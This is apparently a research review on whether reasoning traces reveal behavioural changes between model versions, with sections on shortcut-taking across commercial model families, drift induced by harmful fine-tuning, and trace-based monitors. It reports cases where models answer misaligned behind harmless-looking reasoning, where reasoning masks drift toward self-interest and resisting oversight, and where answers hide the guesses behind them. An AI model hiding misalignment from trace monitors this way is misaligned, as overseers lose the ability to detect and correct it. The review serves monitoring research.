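A researcher who trains a model knows exactly which version produced each trace. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used this to study whether models learn to change their approach partway through a problem. They trained Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps.

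Every checkpoint received the same questions. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers collected eight traces for each of 500 mathematics problems at four temperatures and ten checkpoints, or 160,000 traces per model. They followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, over 20 checkpoints and also gave it cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles.

GPT-4o labelled reasoning shifts, where the model being studied abandons one approach for another. Its labels had a kappa of 0.73 across different wordings of the labelling instructions and 0.79 against the majority human label. The table gives the results for mathematics, with all checkpoints and temperatures combined.

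| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Shifts were rare and usually occurred with wrong answers. Problem difficulty explains part of the gap in accuracy. For the smallest model at a temperature of 0.7, accuracy was 12 points lower when a shift occurred, but only about 6 points lower after controlling for the problem.

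The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 31% to 35% over training. Shifts did not become more common, and they did not reliably help at any stage. The larger models improved more, with Llama rising from 40% to 48%, but the main stage-by-stage analysis is of the smallest model. Training lasted no more than 1,000 steps, which is short, so the finding may not apply to commercial reasoning models.

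Correcting a calculation is different from changing approach, so these results may be compatible with two earlier findings that seem to contradict them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero suddenly began using "wait" more often, and Nyandwi and colleagues found evidence that self-correction is associated with correct answers. Changes of strategy were also rare in ReasonOps.

They also set a stricter test for an "Aha!" moment, which compares a checkpoint with all the earlier ones on the same problem:

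```
1. At every earlier checkpoint, success rate < a
2. At every earlier checkpoint, share of traces with a shift < b
3. At this checkpoint, success rate of traces with a shift
   − success rate of all traces > c

a, b, c = thresholds chosen by the researchers
```

Very few cases passed. The test is useful for studying updates because it includes what earlier versions did. Earlier versions may already have been writing "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and then solving the problem, even when a new version that does so seems to show a new ability.

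The labels can mislead comparisons between versions because the procedure recorded a shift only when the trace contained a verbal cue, such as "wait" or "actually". If training taught a model to change approach without announcing it, the recorded rate of shifts would fall even though the model changed approach as often as before.

The measured rate of shifts also depends heavily on how a shift is defined. The paper reports a rate for DeepSeek-R1 of 4.96% in one analysis of these mathematics problems and no more than 0.25% in another. A researcher who counted shifts one way before an update and the other way after it could find a twentyfold change even if the model's behaviour had stayed the same.

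In a final experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the smallest model each question again, adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Prompted reconsideration can help, even though the model's own changes of approach were usually associated with failure. If a model wrote "wait" more often after an update, that alone would not show whether it had got better or worse.

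### Shortcuts in successive GPT, Gemini and Claude versions

Few developers release their training checkpoints, but outsiders can compare the versions that companies sell. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares such versions by their use of shortcuts, which are solutions that use a guess, a search or an unsupported claim in place of the step a question is designed to test.

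In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate the primes' size, then tested nearby numbers. The researchers count this as a shortcut because the question was meant to test number theory. Others might call it a sensible method, so the label depends on a judgement about the question's purpose as well as on what the model wrote.

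Ren and colleagues gave the successive versions in each family the same 289 difficult questions.

| Family | Versions, oldest first | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

Shortcuts became less common in six of the seven steps between versions, but rose by almost 15 percentage points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. If each version answered each question once, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so the falls in the last steps for GPT and Gemini could easily be due to chance. The fall from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and the rise that followed are far too large to be chance. The study audited 2,577 solutions for this comparison, fewer than the 2,890 that ten versions would produce, so the set is incomplete.

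A single model from outside each family judged all of that family's versions under the same instructions, so it is reasonable to compare Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8. The study's main results are harder to compare because three models voted on each solution, but none could judge its own. Opus 4.7 was one of the three, so its solutions counted as shortcuts only if both other models agreed, while Opus 4.8's needed only two votes out of three. In the main results, which cover a larger set of questions, the shortcut rate rose from 20.9% for Opus 4.7 to 38.2% for Opus 4.8, but the voting rule probably exaggerated the increase.

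Each family had a different judge, so the families cannot be ranked against each other. When three judges assessed the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Gemini Pro's low figures could therefore partly reflect a lenient judge.

Even with one judge, a change in writing style could create a false difference. For instance, Opus 4.8 might write more briefly, and the judge might mistake its valid arguments for unsupported claims. The researchers report that the rise appeared with every judge they tried, so one judge's peculiarities are an unlikely explanation, but all the judges could still share a mistake.

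Ren and colleagues describe their shortcut rates as lower bounds because, on solutions labelled by experts, the three-model panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged only 17% of the other solutions. At those error rates, however, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber misses. The error rates came from a sample with extra suspected shortcuts, and the family comparisons used single judges, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison figures are too high or too low.

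### Solutions are not raw traces

The judges saw only the question and the written solution. The models were told to show their full reasoning, but for the hosted versions in these three families, the written solution is the answer a user receives, not the hidden trace. Opus 4.7 could have found an answer by numerical search in its trace and then written a proper derivation, and the judges would have seen no shortcut. A lower shortcut rate could therefore mean that a version reasons better or that it writes up its work better.

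The thinking setting, which is off by default in Opus 4.8, matters for the same reason. If a version works without a hidden trace, its solution may include guesses and dead ends that the trace would otherwise contain. A researcher would need to confirm that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were run with the same setting before concluding that the update changed how Claude reasons.

Another experiment in the study suggests that presentation is not the whole explanation. The researchers told Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to give a rigorous derivation or admit that they could not. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined to answer 22.5% of questions, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had worked out valid derivations but left them out of their solutions, that share should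 have risen.

Open-weight releases allow a more direct comparison. Successive versions remain available and their raw traces are visible, so a researcher could run successive DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi models on the same questions and measure their behaviour separately. The ReasonOps classifier could usually distinguish Kimi K2's traces from K2.5's, and LOT could separate AceReason from the model its developers started with, but these studies set out to identify the source of a trace, not to relate traces to behaviour. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had raw traces and accuracy for each checkpoint, but for models they had trained themselves. None of these studies links a change in raw traces between two public releases to a separately measured change in behaviour.

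### Explaining the change itself

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining the old and new versions of a model separately would not explain the difference between them. They call their alternative XAI-delta, combining the abbreviation for explainable artificial intelligence with the usual symbol for a change.

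They start with a behaviour that can be measured, such as the share of urgent medical questions on which a model tells the user to get help immediately. A behavioural shift occurs when this measure changes by more than a chosen threshold:

```
change = B(new version) − B(old version)
behavioural shift if |change| > threshold

B = the measured behaviour
```

In their invented example, an original model recommends urgent help in 85% of cases. This rises to 90% after training on medical facts, then falls to 20% after the developer adds a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second change counts as a shift. Their definition of an update thus includes a new prompt, so it covers some changes that Facchini would call version drift.

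Setting the threshold requires researchers to state how much change matters. However, comparing each version only with the one before it can miss slow drift. If the rate fell by 5 points in each of six updates, no update would count as a shift, despite a total fall of 30 points. Ciaperoni and colleagues mention statistical methods for finding change points in a series, and researchers could also compare each new version with the original.

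They argue against explaining each version separately because an explanation of the new version alone cannot distinguish features it acquired in the update from features it already had. Their example is a small Qwen model that they trained on bad medical advice. For one question about a mild headache, a standard method identified "headache" as the word that most influenced the new model's response. Comparing the two versions showed that the influence of "mild" had increased the most, which is a more plausible clue to why the new model was less likely to recommend urgent help.

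The result of subtracting one explanation from the other could reflect training in general rather than the bad advice in particular. The researchers therefore trained a placebo model in the same way on correct medical advice. Its rate of urgent recommendations did not change significantly, while the rate for the model trained on bad advice fell by between 8.6 and 29.0 points (95% confidence interval).

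Copying the old model's internal activity at one late layer into the new model raised the rate of urgent recommendations by 11.8 points, but had no significant effect on the placebo model. This kind of evidence is much stronger than a difference between two descriptions, because it comes from changing the suspected cause and observing how the behaviour changes.

Ciaperoni and colleagues did not use reasoning traces, but their argument also applies to traces. If Opus 4.7's solutions contained as many guesses as Opus 4.8's, the guesses would not explain a fall in accuracy between the two versions. Even if Opus 4.8 did guess more, the increase could be a side effect of the update rather than the cause of the fall. For open models, a researcher could test this by editing the guesses out of the new version's traces and checking whether the old behaviour returned, much as Chen and colleagues edited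 the habits they had found with LOT.

One objection is that users mainly need to know that a model has changed, which ordinary behavioural tests can detect. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that these tests cannot predict the next change or show how to reverse it. This is a good reason to seek explanations, but not every use requires one. A hospital could reject an update because the model stopped recommending urgent care, without knowing why.

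### Four combinations of change

An update can change only a model's traces, only its behaviour, both or neither. Each example in the table shows one of these outcomes, though not all of the examples are updates.

| | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace stays the same** | The same open weights run twice on the same software | Qwen2.5-1.5B becomes more accurate in training, but does not change approach more often |
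| **Trace changes** | Gemini 3 Flash's traces shrink by 74% in a conversation, while its accuracy barely falls | DeepSeek-R1-Zero writes longer traces with more "wait", and its accuracy rises |

When neither the traces nor the solutions change, a monitor that compares traces should not report a change. Running the same open weights twice is the clearest example, because the researcher controls the software and can confirm that the files are identical. Facchini's repeated test of GPT-4.1, a hosted model, is a partial example. The model's decisions did not detectably change over five weeks, but there were no traces to compare.

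Gemini produced shorter traces in Rodionov and colleagues' tests with unrelated context. That difference in length would cause a false alarm in a comparison of model versions, and so could a new summariser, even if the model itself had not changed.

The opposite case, in which behaviour changes but the traces look the same, is more dangerous for anyone relying on traces because the change would go unnoticed. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model, accuracy improved, but the rate of reasoning shifts did not reflect the improvement. The traces may still have changed in ways the researchers did not count, such as containing fewer arithmetic errors. Changes in early decisions, such as the tool choices in Datta and colleagues' study, could be even harder to catch, because an update might alter the choice while the reasoning kept its usual form.

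DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces and accuracy both changed a great deal during training, which is the pattern that people who monitor traces hope to see. But the same training produced both changes, and a single case does not show that the word "wait" is a useful warning sign.

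## Experiments with deliberately changed models, and the design of a test for updates

To learn whether traces give any warning of a change in behaviour, researchers need cases where they already know what changed. They can create these by deliberately altering a model in steps of known size, and then check which measurements change.

### Kaplan's instrument

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) did this with the open models Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan uses "disposition" for a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests, so disposition drift is one kind of behavioural drift.

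Most of the questions come from stems, which are questions written to reveal one disposition each, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Another language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem, which reduces the influence of any one wording.

| Disposition | Answer that counts as aligned | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Declines resources, access or autonomy that the task does not need | 30 stems, 180 paraphrases |
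| Acceptance of oversight | Accepts being stopped or modified | 30 stems, 180 paraphrases |
| Harmful requests | Refuses | 35 single questions |

A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified every reply. Hedged replies counted as not aligned.

Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on a small set of examples. The set always contained answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. Every altered model therefore had the same amount of training.

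Kaplan measured drift against the model trained only on correct advice, which serves the same purpose as Ciaperoni and colleagues' placebo model. The control mattered because Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

### How small a change the instrument can detect

Each model answered every question twice, which provided a null test. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the self-interest scores from the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

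Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The classifier contributed 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, so asking more questions would improve precision much more than finding a better classifier. These percentages cover only random error, and a classifier that misreads one version's style could still bias the result.

Answers to six paraphrases of one stem also tend to be similar, so they carry less information than answers to six unrelated questions. Kaplan accounted for this by resampling whole stems when calculating confidence intervals. In one comparison, this similarity tripled the variance.

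At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest drift that a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. The table gives this figure in percentage points for comparisons where Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
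| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

Many published studies of misalignment report much smaller changes than these. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The main result contrasts two settings of the same altered Qwen models. The first three rows show the percentage-point change in aligned answers compared with the model trained on correct advice. The last two rows show how often the model gave harmful answers to medical questions that were not in its training data.

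| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest: Llama | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

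With reasoning on, a tester would have found nothing wrong until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, although the drop at 25% was too small to distinguish from noise. The model's internal activations also shifted steadily. At 75%, a reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful model.

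A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. When Kaplan allowed the 75% model 256 tokens of reasoning, a limit that usually cut the reasoning off partway, the self-interest drift fell from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots. Drift was 15 points with the dots, 5 with the model's own reasoning and 23 with neither. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter, but the effect of the dots is uncertain.

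Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the developer's original safety training. Finally, every version gave more aligned answers with reasoning on, which leaves less room for differences to show, but a gap of 30 points would still be visible. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

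### Whether the traces showed the change

Kaplan applied the self-interest classifier to the last 4,000 characters of each trace to check whether the altered models had reasoned their way to a selfish conclusion and then given a respectable answer.

| Harmful share | Aligned traces | Aligned answers | Misaligned trace, aligned answer | Aligned trace, misaligned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 4 of 350 | 6 of 350 |
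| 75% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 6 of 349 | 5 of 349 |
| 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 5 of 335 | 22 of 335 |

The traces were about as well aligned as the answers in the first two rows. From 0% to 75%, the share of aligned traces fell by 2.3 points, which is only about 1.5 standard errors even if every reply counts as independent. Judging by the table, someone reading these traces might also have missed the change, but Kaplan did not test whether readers could tell the versions apart. The check was also coarse, because Kaplan had validated the classifier on answers, not on reasoning.

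Other features of the traces did change, but they would have been poor warning signs. The unmodified model almost never ran out of tokens before answering. The model trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of questions, and the fully harmful one on 40%. An observer could have inferred from these rates that someone had retrained the model, but learned very little about whether the training was harmful.

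Mentions of being tested were even less useful. They appeared in 11% to 15% of traces from the unmodified model and the medical fine-tunes, including those whose answers had clearly drifted. When Kaplan instead put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified model's prompt, mentions rose to 75%, but its answers did not drift. A monitor that counted these mentions would have missed the drift in the fine-tunes and raised a false alarm about the unmodified model.

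*Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) found different behaviour in a larger model. According to Kaplan, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with reasoning off, then tested it with reasoning on. The model still gave misaligned answers, and the traces before them often contained harmless-sounding justifications that a monitor missed. Similarly, when trace and answer disagreed in Kaplan's fully harmful model, the trace was usually aligned and the answer misaligned. Chua and colleagues trained only on all-correct or all-harmful data and did not test the same model with reasoning off, so their experiment could not show whether reasoning was hiding part of the drift.

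Kaplan also cites an opposite case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Between 40% and 80% of its misaligned responses contained misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned final answer, so reading the traces would have exposed misalignment that was absent from the final answers. Whether traces reveal a change seems to depend on how the model acquired it.

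### How far the result extends

The gap between the two settings at 75% is far too large to be noise. The point at which drift appears with reasoning on is less certain, because there was only one training run at each of 90%, 95% and 99%. Scores for the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and the comparisons with reasoning on used several servers. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and queried the model again, which may have hidden some drift.

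The study has one author and covers two small models. Kaplan induced the drift by fine-tuning and did not test any provider's update. In the hand check of the classifier, an AI assistant labelled all 60 replies and Kaplan labelled 20 of them. Other researchers have yet to show that the result holds for larger models or other kinds of training.

Reasoning does not generally make answers safer either. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in unmodified Qwen3 models of four sizes. At every size, unsafe answers were more common with reasoning on, by between 1.7 and 9.1 points. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on had almost no effect on refusals, changing the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 points in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

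Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning made three open models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, but made gpt-oss-20b refuse both more often. Once a model had written the first fifth of its trace, different continuations rarely changed whether it complied. About 74% of the apparent changes of decision in the traces came when the outcome was already almost certain.

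These studies mostly concern harmful requests to unmodified models, so they do not contradict Kaplan's finding about self-interest in altered ones. But they mean a tester cannot predict which setting will look worse, so the behavioural test should cover both when the provider allows it.

### Tracking the average trace

A different proposal is to watch the traces as a whole, without labelling them. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed such a monitor for AI agents at financial institutions. An embedding model turns each trace into a list of numbers, called a vector. The institution averages the vectors of traces it has approved, and compares this baseline with the average of recent traces:

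```
D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| × |p|)

g = average vector of the approved traces
p = average vector of the most recent traces
```

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. D is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

To set the alarm threshold for D, the institution repeatedly draws two random samples from the approved traces and calculates D between them. For the highest-risk agents, the threshold is the value that D exceeds in only 5% of these draws. One sample must have 500 traces and the other 100, to match the baseline and the recent average in real use. In the simulation, a threshold based on two halves of 250 flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time, because an average of 100 traces is noisier than an average of 250. A moderate excess over the threshold leads to human review, and a large one takes the agent out of service.

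The evidence for the monitor is a simulation of 17 agents that used vectors of random numbers instead of traces written by a language model. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose vectors the researchers had shifted and none of the other ten. But the shifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds, so the simulation gives little idea of how the method would handle a subtle change in real text.

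Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a trace may not reflect what produced the answer. They treat drift in the embeddings as a reason for review, not as proof that the underlying reasoning has changed or become unsafe. They also require a new baseline whenever the provider releases a new model version, because its traces may have a different average embedding even if nothing is wrong. The monitor could raise an alarm about an unannounced update, but the alarm would not show whether the update had changed the underlying reasoning or made it unsafe.

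An average can also hide a change. If an update made traces more cautious on half the questions and less cautious on the other half, D could stay close to zero. Kaplan stored the reasoning behind every reply, so researchers could apply the formula to versions whose harmful share is known. That would test the formula much better than random vectors.

### Designing a test for an update

To test whether the next update to a hosted model changes its traces, a researcher needs a fixed set of questions on several subjects, since LOT's success with AceReason varied by subject. The researcher should ask each question in a new conversation, with the same effort level, temperature, token limit and system prompt every time.

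Fixing a model's settings does not guarantee identical outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran the same model on two machines at a temperature of zero, which removes random sampling. The outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines rounded their sums differently. A test for updates therefore needs several traces per question from each version of the model.

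Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake, because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, every chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

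The comparison should be paired, with the researcher subtracting the old score from the new score on each question and then averaging the differences. Some questions cause a lot of backtracking in every version of the model, and subtraction removes much of this shared variation. Traces of the same question are not independent observations, so the sample size is the number of questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for this dependence by resampling whole groups of related answers, and can also estimate how many questions a test needs.

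A hosted system can also vary between dates without an update, so the researcher should collect at least two batches before the update and two after it, each on a different date.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher asks 200 questions in each of four separate weeks, collects two traces per question, and labels the traces with seven categories. One category is backtracking, measured as a share of segments.

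| Batch | Version | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Old | 7.8% |
| Week 3 | Old | 8.2% |
| Week 5 | New | 9.9% |
| Week 7 | New | 10.1% |

Backtracking averages 8% in the old version and 10% in the new one. The batches from each version agree closely, so ordinary variation between weeks probably does not explain the difference. If the two old batches had been 7% and 9%, the same averages would have been much weaker evidence of an update.

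The change is not the same on every question. Suppose that the 200 paired differences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

```
standard error = 10 / √200 = 0.707, or about 0.71 points
z = (10 − 8) / 0.707 = 2.83
```

The value of z is the change measured in standard errors. For one label, the usual threshold is 1.96, which an unchanged model would exceed 5% of the time. With seven independent labels, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5% by the number of labels, which gives 0.71% per label and raises the threshold to 2.69. The rise in backtracking has a z of 2.83, so it still exceeds the threshold.

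In this example, the test detects the change only if it pairs the two versions' results by question. If backtracking varied between questions with a standard deviation of 12 points in each version, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of 1.2 points and a z of only 1.67.

Even so, the test is not very sensitive. If the true shift is exactly 2 points, z values from repeated tests will scatter around 2.83, and only about 56% of the tests will exceed the 2.69 threshold and detect the shift. If the researcher had named backtracking in advance as the only label of interest, the threshold would be 1.96, and about 81% of tests would detect the shift.

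Whether the researcher should collect more traces per question or ask more questions depends on the source of the variation. Suppose that, of the variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10), 36 comes from real differences in how the update affects each question and 64 from the randomness of the traces. Collecting more traces per question reduces only the 64.

| Questions | Traces per question from each version | Total traces | Chance of finding a true 2-point shift |
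|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1,600 | 56% |
| 200 | 8 | 3,200 | 77% |
| 312 | 4 | 2,496 | 80% |
| 400 | 4 | 3,200 | 90% |

For the same total of 3,200 traces, doubling the number of questions is clearly better than doubling the number of traces per question. Smaller shifts take more traces to detect. Finding a 1-point shift 80% of the time would take about 1,250 questions, with four traces per question from each version.

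A test with low sensitivity also exaggerates the changes it finds. With 200 questions, the measured shift must be at least 1.9 points to pass the threshold, so a true shift of 1 point can pass only if chance nearly doubles it. Kaplan saw a similar effect when a small preliminary run suggested that fully harmful training reduced aligned answers on self-interest by about 18 points, but the main experiment, with new questions, showed a reduction of 12. A researcher who finds a change in one label should repeat the test with new questions before reporting the size of the change.

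If the test detects no change, the researcher should report how large a change it could have missed. Suppose backtracking had risen by only 0.3 points, with the same standard error. The 90% confidence interval would run from −0.9 to 1.5, which would be good evidence against a rise of more than 1.5 points but would not rule out a smaller one.

### Why a significant change is only a reason to look

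A z of 2.83 makes chance an unlikely explanation for the rise in backtracking. The cause could still be a new summariser, a hidden instruction or a change in wording that misleads the annotator. Even a real increase would not show whether the new version is better or worse.

The researcher therefore needs a behavioural measure that does not use the traces, such as the share of medical questions that receive unsafe advice. This measure should have its own questions, null test and stated sensitivity. Choosing it before looking at the traces prevents the researcher from searching for a behaviour that happens to fit the change.

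Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest starting with a simple measure, the share of requests on which two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. They stress that a value above zero is not itself a failure, since the new outcome may be better, and they use the measure to identify requests for inspection. The measure also needs a null test that compares a version with itself. Kaplan notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for another.

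If backtracking rises while unsafe advice stays within a narrow bound, the change is in style or in some behaviour the test did not cover. If both rise, the researcher still has to show that they are connected. If unsafe advice rises but the frequency of every label stays about the same, the researcher should base the next step on the behavioural result.

An alarm from a trace test is weaker evidence of harm if harmless updates often trigger it too. Suppose a provider makes 20 updates, of which 2 make the model's advice worse. If the test flags both of these and 12 of the 18 harmless ones, only 2 of its 14 alarms (14%) are correct. Kaplan's correct-advice model ran out of tokens far more often than the unmodified model, which suggests that harmless training could trigger many alarms. To estimate the share of correct alarms in practice, researchers would have to run both a trace test and a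 behavioural test on many real updates.
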